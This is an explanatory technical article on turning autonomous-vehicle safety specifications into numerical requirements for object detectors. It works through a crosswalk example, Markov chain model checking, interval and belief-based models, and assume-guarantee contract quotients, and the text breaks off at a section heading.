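# Deriving perception requirements from vehicle safety specifications in autonomous driving

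## Detectors, driving stacks and safety specifications

An autonomous vehicle uses its sensors to steer and brake without a human driver. Regulators and engineers define safety for the vehicle as a whole, for example by requiring that it stop for pedestrians or kill fewer people per hour than human drivers do. The vehicle's object detector is a program that turns sensor readings into a list of nearby people, cars and other objects. Engineers usually build and test it separately, with its own metrics. Deriving perception requirements means working back from the vehicle's safety requirement to numerical limits for the detector, such as how often it may miss a pedestrian or how late it may report one.

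### The modular stack

The usual starting point is a modular stack, a chain of programs in which each passes its result to the next. *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh, Hari and colleagues, 2021), a paper from NVIDIA, describes a typical one. Cameras, radars and lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses) observe the surroundings. A perception module finds objects in the sensor data, and a localization module places the car on a map. Further modules predict where moving objects will go, plan a path, and convert the path into steering and braking commands. Perception usually has two steps. Detection finds objects in a single sensor frame, meaning one image or one laser scan. Tracking links detections of the same object across successive frames and gives the object a speed and direction.

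The planner's only information about the street is a world model, which lists each object's type, shape, position, velocity and acceleration. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, even a flawless planner will drive as if the pedestrian were not there. Engineers can sometimes prove that a planner obeys its rules, but these proofs assume that the world model matches the real world, as Badithela points out in the thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*.

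Some developers replace separate modules with an end-to-end design, in which one neural network maps sensor data to driving commands. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) see potential for better performance in this approach. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the trend but argue that modular designs remain necessary, because they are more transparent and separate teams can develop and replace the parts. Requirements on a detector are hard to apply to a network that has no detector with output someone can inspect.

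### A car and a crosswalk

Badithela uses a deliberately small scene in which a car drives along a straight road towards a crosswalk. The road consists of one-metre cells, C₁ to Cₖ, with the crosswalk in Cₖ. The crosswalk holds a pedestrian, some other object such as a trash can, or nothing, and this stays the same throughout the approach. The car's map gives the position of the crosswalk, so the car only has to determine what, if anything, is on it.

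At every time step, the detector reports one of the three possibilities and the planner picks a speed based on that report. If the detector reports a pedestrian, the planner tries to stop the car in Cₖ₋₁, the last cell before the crosswalk. If the car is too close and too fast to stop there, it brakes as hard as it can. After either of the other reports, the car drives on. The report may change from one step to the next, and the car's speed changes with it.

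### Counting a detector's errors

To measure a detector, engineers run it on recordings in which people have already labelled every object, and compare. The comparison goes into a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true class, how often the detector reports each possible class. Badithela built several from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving, using a lidar-based detector called PointPillars. These are the counts for objects 11 to 20 metres from the car:

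| Detector's report | Truly a pedestrian | Truly another obstacle | Truly nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 5,443 | 87 | 963 |
| Other obstacle | 45 | 12,406 | 354 |
| Nothing | 2,734 | 1,949 | 12,668 |
| Total | 8,222 | 14,442 | 13,985 |

The detection rate (also called recall, or the true positive rate) is the share of real objects of a class that the detector reports correctly. For pedestrians it is 5,443 out of 8,222, or 66%. The remaining 2,779 are misses, real objects that the detector does not report or reports as something less dangerous. The detector reported 45 of these pedestrians as some other obstacle and did not report the rest. A false alarm is a report of an object that is not there or is less dangerous than reported. The pedestrian row contains 963 + 87 = 1,050 false alarms. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 5,443 out of 6,493, or 84%.

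Dividing each count by its column total gives the probability of each report for a given truth, which is the form of the matrix used by the methods for computing vehicle safety. The right-hand column is somewhat suspect because empty road, unlike pedestrians, has no natural unit to count, so the number of correct reports of "nothing" depends on how the evaluator divides the space.

The detector in the table misses a third of pedestrians in single scans, but a car takes many scans as it approaches a crosswalk, so this rate alone does not show that the detector is unfit for the road. How much the repeated scans help depends on whether the misses are independent, which a confusion matrix does not show. The miss rate can also be calculated only where somebody has labelled the truth. Schubert and colleagues, who also use a crosswalk example, treat the probability of missing a pedestrian as the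 critical quantity to monitor while driving, but note that a moving car cannot measure it directly. The car has to rely on proxies such as the disagreement between several neural networks, the weather or the time of day.

Most detectors give each candidate object a confidence score and report the objects that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms. Badithela remarks that developers often choose the threshold ad hoc.

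### Two ways to state the vehicle's requirement

A system-level specification is a safety requirement on the behaviour of the whole vehicle rather than of any one module. It is commonly either a logical rule with a required probability or a maximum rate of harm per hour.

Badithela writes the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. Two of its operators matter most here. "Always" (□) means that a statement holds in every state from now on, and "eventually" (◇) means that it holds in at least one of them. "Always" suits prohibitions, such as never hitting anyone. "Eventually" suits progress, such as getting past the crosswalk at some point, and without some demand of that kind a car could satisfy every prohibition by staying parked. For the crosswalk there are three rules:

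- φ₁ = □(no pedestrian → not standing in Cₖ₋₁). With no pedestrian there, the car never stops at the crosswalk.
- φ₂ = □(pedestrian → standing in Cₖ₋₁, or not in Cₖ₋₁). With a pedestrian there, the car is never in the last cell without standing still.
- φ₃ = □(not standing in any of C₁ to Cₖ₋₂). The car never stops early.

All three formulas use "always", and φ₃ ensures progress by ruling out a halt further back. The full specification φ requires all three.

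Because the detector errs at random, no planner can guarantee φ. An engineer can instead require a minimum satisfaction probability, the probability that a drive from a given starting state s₀ meets the specification, for example P(s₀ ⊨ φ) ≥ 0.99. Even a car that satisfies φ with probability 0.99 at each crosswalk will break a rule about once every ten hours if it comes to ten crosswalks an hour, though many of those violations would be needless stops rather than collisions.

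Regulators tend to express acceptable risk as a rate. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles leaves the acceptance criterion to the manufacturer, but a footnote gives an indicative value of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would accumulate that many hours in a little under three years. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains in its guidance that the figure comes from aggregate accident data and does not account for how well a careful and competent driver performs. The guidance also lets manufacturers use an injury rate, a collision rate or the energy of impact. A collision rate is the most convenient of these for work on detectors, because it only requires establishing whether a miss leads to a collision, and not whether the collision is fatal, which depends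 largely on speed.

In a rule close to the crosswalk scene, the same regulation requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h. Elsewhere, for people who step into the car's path, the regulation assumes a braking deceleration of 6 m/s², with 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds to reach full force. Under these assumptions, a car at 60 km/h needs about 27 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.64 seconds without braking. A detector that first reports the pedestrian at 20 metres therefore does so too late, however good its average score. In Badithela's counts for 21 to 30 metres, PointPillars has a detection rate of 62% per scan. The counts include no pedestrians beyond 40 metres, so they provide no evidence for a car that needs a longer distance to stop.

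More recent rules move further from fixed numbers. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Such a system has to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, records that the drafts relied less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough). The manufacturer therefore has to work out what matching a competent driver requires of a detector.

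### Why nobody writes the detector's requirement directly

Carmakers conventionally derive requirements for parts by listing the hazards, setting a safety goal for each, and dividing the goals among the components. Two standards frame this work. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the first part of ISO 26262, defines that standard's scope as hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead camera. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but fall short because of gaps in the specification or the limits of sensors and algorithms. It would apply, for example, to a detector that misses a pedestrian at dusk even though every part is working. Ullrich and colleagues share the view that neither standard adequately addresses the problems specific to AI.

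Detectors are hard to specify partly because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, whereas an engineer can specify a brake by its deceleration and then measure it. Badithela notes that the same problem arises in the far easier task of sorting handwritten digits. Without a definition to program, developers train detectors on labelled examples, so any requirement has to be statistical. It has to be based on how many labelled pedestrians the detector finds, and somebody has to choose the required number.

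Benchmark scores are a poor guide to that choice because they average over errors that matter and errors that don't. Suppose five pedestrians stand in a group 20 metres ahead. The planner only needs a detection showing that someone is there, so missing one of the five doesn't affect its decision. The ordinary confusion matrix still records a miss, and counts it the same as missing the only pedestrian on a crosswalk.

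Researchers disagree about which score should be high. Singh and colleagues suggest that a highway calls for both a high detection rate and high precision, while in a pedestrian zone a high detection rate alone may be enough. Badithela finds that maximizing the detection rate for pedestrians does not always produce the safer system, even in the small crosswalk scene, because it makes the car more likely to stop when nobody is waiting, which φ₁ forbids. The disagreement is mostly about the specification. Singh and colleagues are right if the specification tolerates needless stops. But a car that stops for no reason may well be hit from behind, and if the specification counts such stops as failures, false alarms need a limit too.

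In practice, perception requirements have come largely from experience. Singh and colleagues report that subject-matter experts set them conservatively and apply the same ones across different driving conditions. The requirements therefore demand more accuracy than necessary in some situations and too little in others, such as at an intersection where a car approaches fast from the side.

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies in 2021 and 2022 for *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, and 17 of them raised the problem of breaking requirements down. One interviewee could work out roughly what accuracy the vehicle's function needed, but not how precise the training labels had to be. Another wondered whether recognizing 99% of bounding boxes (the boxes a detector draws around objects) was enough. One approach was to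 spread detection over several sensors and algorithms, so that they would be very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. Each part can then have a looser requirement, provided that the parts do not fail in the same conditions.

*Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) reports continuing difficulties, based on interviews in 2025 with 16 people from companies and research institutes. Documented accuracy thresholds often lag behind the software they are supposed to govern. One engineer described calculating accuracy over all the scenarios and then taking the worst. This ties the number to driving situations, but it also lets one demanding scenario set the standard for every other. Both studies drew mainly on the Swedish car industry, and confidentiality kept the practitioners in the earlier one from disclosing their targets. The studies are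 good evidence that engineers find the task hard, but they don't show what detection rates companies demand.

### Forwards and backwards

Engineers can also use calculation instead of experience, working either forwards or backwards. To work forwards, an engineer takes a detector's confusion matrix M, a planner K and a scene, and computes f(M, K), the probability that the car satisfies its safety specification. The engineer can do this with, for instance, a Markov chain, a model in which the car moves between states with fixed probabilities. To work backwards, the engineer fixes the required probability p and looks for the matrices M that satisfy f(M, K) ≥ p.

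Unlike the forward question, which has one answer, the backward question usually has many. A three-class matrix has six free numbers because each column of probabilities must add up to one. At the crosswalk, the planner drives on in the same way whether the detector reports "other obstacle" or "nothing", so only three numbers matter: how often the detector reports a pedestrian when there is one, when there is another object, and when there is nothing. Even so, a region of combinations may reach p, and someone has to turn that region into a requirement that a detector team can test.

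Singh and colleagues propose searching for the region in simulation. They add errors to the world model at each time step, let the planner drive on the faulty version, and record the error sequences under which the car still keeps a safe distance from everything else. Other researchers use contracts, which specify what a component must deliver under given assumptions about its surroundings, and solve for the missing component's contract. Both results depend on K. A planner that approaches the crosswalk more slowly leaves the detector more time to correct itself, so it may reach the same p with a worse detector. A detection rate derived for one planner therefore does not carry over to another.

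## Computing vehicle safety from a detector's error rates

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates vehicle safety from a detector's error rates for the crosswalk scene. Methods that derive detector requirements run this calculation in reverse, so they make the same assumptions.

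### The car and its three rules

The car's state is its cell and its speed, v, in cells per time step. In each step the car advances v cells, and the controller (the part of the planner that chooses the next speed) can change the speed by at most one. A car in C₁ at speed 3 is in C₄ one step later, at speed 2, 3 or 4.

The rules are φ₁ to φ₃ from the crosswalk scene, which require the car to stop in Cₖ₋₁ if there is a pedestrian, not to stop there otherwise, and never to stop earlier. The version of φ₂ given with that scene comes from Badithela's later thesis chapter, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, and restricts only the cell Cₖ₋₁. Taken literally, it would let a car at speed 2 move from Cₖ₋₂ straight onto the crosswalk. The 2021 formula, □(pedestrian → standing in Cₖ₋₁, or in an earlier cell), closes that gap by covering every cell from Cₖ₋₁ onwards. However,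 the 2021 paper has an error in φ₃, where the printed formula also forbids standing in Cₖ₋₁, which φ₂ requires when there is a pedestrian. The accompanying text gives the correct limit, Cₖ₋₂.

The controller has one plan for each label. After "pedestrian", it follows a plan for stopping in Cₖ₋₁ that the program TuLiP generated from the rules. After "other obstacle", it slows the car by one unit per step to speed 1 and keeps it at that speed. After "nothing", it speeds the car up by one unit per step to its top speed.

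### From the matrix to a Markov chain

The construction is short:

1. Fix the true object on the crosswalk, for example a pedestrian. This picks out one column of the confusion matrix.
2. Take one vehicle state and one possible label, and look up the state to which the controller would move the car.
3. Add the label's probability, read from the column, to the transition between those two states.
4. Repeat for every label and every vehicle state.
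5. Give the finished chain and the rules to a probabilistic model checker, a program such as Storm or PRISM that computes the probability that a chain obeys a logical formula.

If two labels lead to the same move, step 3 adds their probabilities, so Pr(s → s′) = Σ M(y, object), summed over the labels y for which the controller moves the car from s to s′. A road of 65 cells and 11 speeds (0 to 10) give 715 vehicle states, which require 2,145 look-ups with three labels. Model checkers have handled chains with billions of states.

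The result holds for only one true object, so an engineer builds separate chains for a pedestrian, another obstacle and an empty crosswalk. An engineer who knows how often each occurs can weight the three results by frequency and add them.

The chain gives the right probability because the label is the only random element in the model. Each label leads to exactly one move, so the probabilities of all moves out of a state add up to one. The probability of a drive is the product of its transition probabilities, and the satisfaction probability is the sum of these products over all drives that obey the rules. By construction, the chain has the same drives and transition probabilities as the modelled car, so its satisfaction probability is the same. The published proof adds some measure theory to this argument because drives can be endless. Multiplying the transition probabilities is valid only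 if each label is independent of the labels before it, which the proof assumes without justification.

### A chain worked by hand

Suppose the crosswalk is in C₆, so the car must stop in C₅. The car starts in C₁ at speed 1 and has a top speed of 2. A pedestrian is on the crosswalk, and at each step the detector reports "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "other obstacle" with probability 2/15 and "nothing" with probability 3/15. After a "pedestrian" report, this simple controller slows the car to speed 1, holds that speed as far as C₄ and then brakes to a stop.

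The table shows where the car goes after each label. The last column is easiest to fill in by beginning next to the crosswalk and working back to the start.

| Car now | After "pedestrian" | After "other obstacle" | After "nothing" | Probability of stopping correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₄, speed 1 | C₅, speed 0 | C₅, speed 1: fails | C₅, speed 2: fails | 0.667 |
| C₃, speed 1 | C₄, speed 1 | C₄, speed 1 | C₄, speed 2: too fast | 0.533 |
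| C₂, speed 2 | C₄, speed 1 | C₄, speed 1 | C₄, speed 2: too fast | 0.533 |
| C₂, speed 1 | C₃, speed 1 | C₃, speed 1 | C₃, speed 2: too fast | 0.427 |
| C₁, speed 1 | C₂, speed 1 | C₂, speed 1 | C₂, speed 2 | 0.448 |

In C₄ only the label "pedestrian" makes the car stop, so the probability of success is 10/15 ≈ 0.667. In C₃ two of the labels bring the car to C₄ at speed 1, where it must then stop, so the probability is 12/15 × 0.667 = 0.533. At the start the car can take either branch, so the overall probability is 12/15 × 0.427 + 3/15 × 0.533 = 0.448. A model checker solves the same kind of equations for many more states.

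Adding the probabilities of the two successful drives gives the same total. In the first, the car moves at speed 1 for four steps, with probability (12/15)³ × 10/15 = 0.341. In the second, the detector reports "nothing" in C₁, and the car speeds up and then recovers, with probability 3/15 × 12/15 × 10/15 = 0.107.

Missing the pedestrian in C₁ raises the car's probability of meeting its safety specification from 0.427 to 0.533. This happens because the car then travels faster and reaches C₄ with one fewer label, and each label is another chance for this controller to go wrong. Looking more often would make a human driver safer, but it doesn't help this car because the controller doesn't store earlier labels.

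To stop in C₅, the car must be in C₄ at speed 1 and receive the label "pedestrian" there. The satisfaction probability therefore also cannot exceed the detection rate at that point, whatever happened earlier. The published model has the same dynamics, so the same limit applies.

### The published case

Badithela and colleagues used a road of 65 cells with the crosswalk at C₅₇, and the same pedestrian probabilities as in the example above. They chose C₅₇ to leave just enough room for a car that starts at speed 10 to stop. If the car slows by one unit each step, it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells and stops in C₅₆.

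The car must slow down at every step to stop in time, so each of the first nine labels must be "pedestrian" or "other obstacle", both of which make it slow down. It is then at speed 1, where "other obstacle" would let it keep moving, so the tenth label must be "pedestrian". The probability of stopping correctly is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, which is about 0.089, or one approach in eleven. Badithela and colleagues print the result as 0.895, which is ten times too high.

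The formula also shows why counting misses is a poor way to judge safety. Reporting a pedestrian as another obstacle is a miss, but it does no harm in nine of the ten steps. If the detector had to report "pedestrian" at all ten steps, the probability of success would be only (10/15)¹⁰, or 0.017.

This case is simple enough to calculate by hand which detection rates meet a given safety target. Let a be the probability that the detector reports a pedestrian correctly and b the probability that it reports "other obstacle" instead. The satisfaction probability is then (a + b)⁹ × a. To reach 0.99, the detector needs a detection rate of 99% if all its misses are harmless "other obstacle" reports (a + b = 1), and 99.9% if none are (b = 0). The requirement is therefore a curve of acceptable pairs of a and b, and any single minimum detection rate depends on an assumption about b. Most other cases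 have no compact formula like this, since the car can speed up and recover in many ways. The paper's further experiments, which vary speed, precision and recall, use Storm.

In these figures, a drive is successful once the car has stopped for the pedestrian. If the car kept acting on every label while it waited, an error would start it moving again within a few steps.

### What the calculation assumes

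The 2021 model leaves out a good deal:

- **The scene is static.** A pedestrian is on the crosswalk for the whole approach or not at all. Nobody steps off the kerb when the car is ten metres away.
- **Localization is perfect.** The car knows exactly where it is and where the object is. Only the label can be wrong.
- **There is no tracking.** The car makes no use of earlier frames.
- **The controller acts on each label as if it were correct.** One report of "nothing" is enough to make the car accelerate.
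- **Errors are independent between frames.** Missing a pedestrian once makes another miss no more likely.
- **The matrix is exact and always applies.** The same error rates hold at every distance, and on the road as in the test data.

Badithela's thesis chapter relaxes part of the last assumption by using a separate matrix, built from real recordings, for each ten-metre band of distance. It still assumes a static scene. Its satisfaction probabilities fall far short of the 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that people often expect of such systems. The chapter gives the lack of tracking as one reason, and another is that its detector uses only lidar.

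Whether independence is a cautious assumption depends on the planner. For this controller, it makes the car look less safe than it is. If the detector gave the same label in all ten frames, the fastest car would stop whenever that label was "pedestrian", with probability 0.667 instead of 0.089. For a car with tracking, which may need to detect the pedestrian only once or twice, repeated misses would greatly reduce safety, so assuming independence could make the car look safer than it is.

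### When the detector estimates a position

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the same construction to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The system's neural network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The analysis no longer assumes perfect localization, because the network can get the aircraft's own position wrong. It also lets the true state change during the run, although nothing else on the taxiway moves.

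Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the positions into five classes and the headings into three, and counted TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images. TaxiNet correctly classified 4,748 of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight, so they gave the corresponding transition a probability of 0.675. They then used PRISM to compute the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns by more than 35 degrees.

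They also tested a guard, a set of rules about the network's internal activity that flags images it is likely to misjudge. The system takes a new picture whenever an image fails the check and gives up after a set number of failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and on these the accuracy for heading rose from 70% to 76%. The computed probability of leaving the taxiway also fell. This is useful for setting requirements because a detector that falls short of an accuracy target across all images can still meet it on the images that reach the controller.

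The analysis assumes that the test images are independent samples from a fixed distribution, and that images in operation come from the same distribution. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and call relaxing it a challenging task for future research. The assumption is strong for an outdoor camera because the light and weather change.

### Error rates that are themselves uncertain

A confusion matrix comes from a finite number of examples. If a detector is tested on only 15 pedestrians and detects 10, a 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 38% to 88%. PointPillars detected 5,443 out of 8,222 pedestrians at 11 to 20 metres, which gives an interval from about 65% to 67% if the scans count as independent. A satisfaction probability computed from the fraction alone does not reflect this difference in uncertainty.

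Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the final safety probability. FACT was much slower than PRISM, which analysed a run of 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. FACT could not get beyond four steps within two hours. Păsăreanu and colleagues also left out every error that never occurred in the data. For instance, TaxiNet never mistook the far left of the taxiway for the right, but the data included only 398 images from the far left, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%.

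Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, put the intervals into the model itself. Their example is close to the crosswalk: a car with automatic emergency braking approaches a stationary obstacle and has to stop in time. They build the model in three stages:

1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a confidence interval for a proportion that is never narrower than it should be. To be 95% confident in 20 bins at once, each interval needs a confidence of 99.75%.
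3. They widen each interval, because the detection rate also changes within a bin. A curve fitted to all the data (a logistic regression) provides an estimate of how much.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, which resembles a Markov chain but has ranges instead of fixed transition probabilities. PRISM computes the lowest and highest probabilities that the car stays safe, given those ranges. The true safety probability should lie between the two.

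Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA with the object detector YOLO11. They collected 181,000 readings from 500 runs at a constant 6 m/s. They then did another 500 runs with the braking system in control, starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the car crashed in 330 of them. The bounds from their method contained the true safety probability for every bin width they tried. Badithela's method, which uses a distance-dependent confusion matrix without confidence intervals, gave bounds that never contained it. Adding confidence intervals but not the extra widening gave bounds that contained the true probability only for narrow bins.

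This is the most direct evidence that putting measured error rates into a Markov chain can give the wrong answer, even with plenty of data. However, the new method's guarantee depends on the fitted curve capturing how much the detection rate varies within a bin, and wide bins give very loose bounds. The real confidence is also probably lower than stated, because the confidence intervals treat the readings as independent even though each run contributed around 360 images of the same red Toyota Prius.

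### When the surroundings change

Confidence intervals account for limited data, but not for differences between the environment where the data was collected and the one where the vehicle drives. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a test for this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They build an interval model from data in one environment and compute a lower bound on safety with PRISM. They then collect data in a new environment and estimate, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. If that probability is high, the old safety bound still applies. For a crosswalk, this could mean building the model from recordings in one city and checking it against a few weeks of driving in another.

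Peper and colleagues tried it on two toy problems. In one, an agent moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. Four data sets from the original environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78, and ten from environments with a large systematic error in the estimate all scored zero. The scores separated the two groups cleanly, but the test was easy because the agent's success rate in the shifted environments had already dropped from 100% to about 50% or less. They excluded smaller shifts because they could not be sure whether these counted as a change.

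These scores are medians over all states. The formal guarantee uses the lowest score of any state, but Peper and colleagues found that score too sensitive to states with little data. For a car, the median could be misleading because a detector might perform as before on most of the road but much worse in the last few metres before the crosswalk.

Their bound also depends heavily on the model's resolution. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.036 when they divided the space into tiles one unit wide, and 0.9998 when they divided the same space into tiles half as wide. A low bound may therefore be due to a coarse model rather than a bad detector, and an engineer who derives a requirement from a coarse model will ask for more accuracy than the vehicle needs.

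### A controller that remembers

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) drops the assumption that the controller treats every label as correct. Its system keeps a belief, a probability for each possible true state, and updates it by Bayes' rule with each new label. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which the controller does not observe the true state directly.

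In the crosswalk example, suppose the car's initial belief is that a pedestrian and an empty crosswalk are equally likely. If a pedestrian is there, the detector reports "pedestrian" with probability 10/15 and "nothing" with probability 3/15. If the crosswalk is empty, these two probabilities are swapped. After two reports of "pedestrian", the odds are 100 to 9 that someone is there. If the next report is "nothing", they fall to 10 to 3, a probability of 77%. The 2021 controller would accelerate at this point, but for a controller with a belief, 77% is a good reason to keep slowing down.

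Because the error rates are uncertain, Scarbro and Mangal keep a set of beliefs consistent with the labels so far and with Clopper–Pearson intervals for the rates. A shield (a filter between the controller and the vehicle) allows an action only if it is acceptable with at least a chosen probability under every belief in the set. In four simulated case studies, including TaxiNet, their shields improved safety over existing ones. The version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version based on sampling has no such guarantee.

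A belief performs some of the functions of tracking, but it still relies on the assumption of independent errors, because each update treats the new label as fresh evidence. The interval models of Scarbro and Mangal and of Cleaveland and colleagues allow the error rate to vary between steps within its interval. But if a detector misses a particular pedestrian in a dark coat in every frame, the probability of another miss is close to one, far outside any interval based on pedestrians in general.

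### Doing without the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix needs a short list of possible outputs, but many detectors report continuous quantities such as distance. Two recent approaches don't need such a list. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents one of them. It uses conformal prediction, which calculates from past errors a bound that holds with a chosen probability. The bound can differ from state to state, so large errors far from the crosswalk do not inflate the bound close to it. Reachability analysis then computes every state the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within the bounds. In two case studies, this method gave less pessimistic results than earlier ones.

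*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the matrix with a perception surrogate, a model that produces the detector's output from the true state and random inputs. The method divides the starting states into cells and computes a region for each cell that is certain to contain every possible trajectory. If the whole region is safe, the cell is verified. Otherwise, it is unresolved. A separate search simulates many individual trajectories to look for actual failures.

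An engineer deriving requirements can give a detector team a confusion matrix entry or a bound on position error as a target, and the team can test against it. A surrogate may describe an existing detector more accurately, but a team could not use its internal parameters as targets.

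## Solving for the detector's minimum rates with a contract quotient

*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) works backwards from a required satisfaction probability to detection rates in the crosswalk scene, using an algebra for combining and dividing specifications. Dividing the vehicle's specification by the controller's gives a specification for the detector. The software that carries out the division is also called Pacti.

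### Contracts, refinement and composition

The algebra works on sets of behaviours, where a behaviour assigns a value to every variable in the system. A component is the set of behaviours it can produce, and a property is the set of behaviours that meet some criterion. A contract C = (A, G) consists of two properties, the assumptions A and the guarantees G. A component implements the contract if it satisfies G in every environment that satisfies A. Equivalently, all of its behaviours must lie in G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of behaviours outside A.

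For example, a controller's contract might assume that the detector recognizes at least 60% of pedestrians and guarantee that the car then stops correctly with a probability of at least 0.3. If the detector recognizes only 50%, the assumption fails, and even a controller that never stops the car complies with the contract.

A contract C refines a contract C', written C ≤ C', if A' ⊆ A and G ∪ ¬A ⊆ G' ∪ ¬A'. This means that C assumes no more than C' and guarantees no less, so a component built to C can replace one built to C'. For example, a contract that requires a 95% detection rate refines one that requires 90% under the same assumptions. The stricter contract is the smaller one in this ordering because fewer components can implement it.

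Composition gives the contract of two components working together:

C ∥ C' = ((A ∩ A') ∪ (A ∩ ¬G) ∪ (A' ∩ ¬G'), (G ∪ ¬A) ∩ (G' ∪ ¬A')).

The guarantee is that both components comply with their contracts. The main part of the assumption is A ∩ A', which means that the environment meets both components' assumptions. The terms A ∩ ¬G and A' ∩ ¬G' cover behaviours in which a component's assumptions hold but it fails to meet its guarantee. Compliant components never produce these behaviours, so including them is harmless. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) explain in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* that each component is part of the other's environment. The outside world therefore only has to meet the assumptions that the components don't already meet for each other.

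### The quotient

Let C = (A, G) be the vehicle's contract and C' = (A', G') the controller's. The quotient is the contract for the missing component, here the detector:

C/C' = (A ∩ (¬A' ∪ G'), (A' ∩ G) ∪ ¬A ∪ (A' ∩ ¬G')).

| Part | Where it stands | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Assumption | The vehicle is in the conditions that its own contract covers. |
| ¬A' ∪ G' | Assumption | The controller complies with its contract: if its assumptions hold, so do its guarantees. |
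| A' ∩ G | Guarantee | The controller's assumptions hold, and so do the vehicle's guarantees. |
| ¬A | Guarantee | Or else the vehicle is outside the conditions that its contract covers. |
| A' ∩ ¬G' | Guarantee | Or else the controller has its assumptions met and fails anyway. |

Together, ¬A and A' ∩ ¬G' form the complement of the quotient's assumption, so the detector's obligations lapse only when its own assumptions fail. In logical notation, the guarantee is A ⇒ (A' ∧ (G' ⇒ G)). Within the vehicle's design conditions, the detector must keep the controller's assumptions true and make the vehicle's guarantees true whenever the controller meets its own guarantees.

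Engineers can easily forget the A' in this guarantee when they write a requirement by hand. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, give an example in which perception already exists and the controller is the missing part. Their simulated warehouse robot has to stay 0.40 metres away from a worker who crosses its path. Its perception system reports people's positions within the stated error only while the robot turns slowly enough for camera images and lidar scans to line up. The quotient therefore includes a limit on the turning rate. A requirement that covered only the robot's mission would omit this limit, so a controller could meet the requirement and still make the robot unsafe. Unit tests that use an ideal stand-in for perception would not reveal the problem, because the stand-in works at any turning rate.

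The quotient is the largest solution of C' ∥ X ≤ C, which means that it is the least demanding contract X that makes the whole system work. To prove this, first put every contract in canonical form by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A. This changes neither the acceptable environments nor the implementations, and it shortens the quotient to (A ∩ G', (G ∩ A') ∪ ¬(A ∩ G')). Write X = (a, g). By the definitions of composition and refinement, C' ∥ X ≤ C means:

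- g ∩ G' ⊆ G, and
- A ∩ G' ∩ g ⊆ a ∩ A'.

In the same way, X ≤ C/C' means:

- A ∩ G' ⊆ a, and
- A ∩ G' ∩ g ⊆ G ∩ A'.

These two pairs of conditions are equivalent. For a behaviour in all of A, G' and g, both pairs require that it also lie in a, A' and G. Any behaviour outside A lies in G because C is canonical, and any behaviour outside g lies in a because X is canonical. So X solves the problem exactly when it refines the quotient.

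However, the quotient is the least demanding detector requirement only relative to the controller's contract. If the contract understates how well the controller copes with errors, the quotient will be stricter than the vehicle needs.

The problem of finding a missing component predates contracts. In 1983 Merlin and Bochmann showed how to derive the specification of one module of a communication protocol from those of the whole protocol and the other modules. Circuit designers worked on a similar problem, finding which replacements for part of a circuit would preserve the whole circuit's function. *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (Íncer Romeo, Villa and colleagues, 2020) credits Negulescu with introducing the algebra of assume-guarantee contracts, under the name "process spaces", and Benveniste and colleagues with reintroducing it for engineered systems in general. The closed formula for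 the quotient first appeared in a 2018 conference paper, *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. In the 2020 paper, Íncer Romeo and colleagues proved that the solutions in these fields all have the same form. In ordinary logic, for instance, the weakest statement x that, together with a, implies b is "a implies b".

### How Pacti computes a usable result

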